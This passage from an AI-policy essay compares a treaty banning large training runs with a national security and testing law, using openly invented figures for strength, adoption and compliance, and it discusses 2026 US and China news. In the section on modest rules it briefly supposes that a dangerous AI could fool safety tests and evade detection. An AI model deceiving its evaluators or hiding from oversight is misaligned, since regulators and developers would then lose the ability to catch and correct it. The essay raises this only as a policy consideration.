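*Strength* is the share of harm a rule would prevent if everyone obeyed it, and *compliance* is the share of that protection achieved in practice. The example below uses invented numbers to compare a treaty that bans large training runs with a national law on security and testing. The law appears twice because people disagree about how much such laws can do.

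| Policy | Strength | Chance of adoption | Compliance | Expected protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty banning large runs | 90% | 5% | 80% | 3.6% |
| Security and testing law, optimistic view | 15% | 60% | 70% | 6.3% |
| Security and testing law, pessimistic view | 3% | 60% | 70% | 1.3% |

On the optimistic view, the law is worth more than the treaty, although the treaty is six times as strong. The treaty would need about a 9% chance of adoption to match the law. On the pessimistic view, the treaty is worth almost three times as much as the law even with a 5% chance of adoption. Someone worried about criminals and careless laboratories may find 15% reasonable, while someone who expects a superintelligent AI to defeat ordinary security will think even 3% is too high.

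The treaty's low chance of adoption is a guess, with some support from recent politics. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a September bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. Congress has not adopted it. The same week, seventeen Democratic senators asked President Trump to consider a mutual pause with China, according to *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (IANS, 2026).

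Trump and President Xi agreed to something much more modest. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the two governments would begin talks by November. They also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, and expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. That is close to what Koonin would predict, though even a dialogue about superintelligence might have seemed unlikely a year earlier.

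Campaigners should also care less about a policy's chance of adoption than about how much they can change it. If a year of campaigning raised the treaty's chance from 5% to 6%, it would add 0.72 percentage points of expected protection. Raising the law's chance from 60% to 70% would add 1.05 points on the optimistic view but only 0.21 on the pessimistic one. An unlikely policy can therefore be worth campaigning for if few people are working on it and its chance is easy to raise.

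Compliance is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate because it has to reflect how much risk each company poses, not just how many companies obey. If four of five developers comply but the fifth accounts for half the danger, compliance is at most 50%. It could be negative if the careful developers stop and the careless one takes the lead. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that an unenforceable rule may be worse than none, because it creates an illusion of oversight and burdens those who obey. They also cite research on crime finding that the certainty of being caught deters people far more than the severity of the punishment. A treaty with good inspectors and modest penalties may therefore achieve more than one that relies on severe penalties but inspects poorly.

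### What modest rules can do

Some supporters of an international ban on superintelligence welcome weak rules but are pessimistic about what they can achieve. Most frontier companies already publish safety frameworks, so requiring them changes little and may encourage companies to promise less. Mandatory tests have a small chance of catching a catastrophic problem, but an AI that could cause one may also be able to fool the tests. Telling the government about a large training run does nothing by itself. Security against theft would help a lot, but requirements strict enough to stop a foreign intelligence service would no longer be weak.

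A simple security duty might have prevented the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that this is too pessimistic about preventing accidents. It is less clear that such a duty would restrain a much more capable model that was trying to avoid detection.

Weak rules may matter more for the stronger rules they make possible later than for their direct effects. A government can't enforce a cap on training unless it knows who has the chips and who is planning large runs, so reporting duties are a first step towards a cap. Whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports can reveal alarming behaviour, which may persuade legislators to go further. Persuading them this way depends on luck, because an incident has to happen and somebody has to notice it before the damage is irreversible.

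A modest law could also make the treaty less likely to be adopted if politicians decide they have dealt with the problem. Psychological studies of whether agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one have had mixed results, and a legislature may not behave like an individual. On the pessimistic view, the law provides about 2.1 points of protection once it is in force. If passing it raised the treaty's chance of adoption from 5% to 8%, that would add about 2.2 points, roughly doubling the law's value. If it made legislators complacent and lowered the chance to 2%, the loss would cancel the law's entire benefit.
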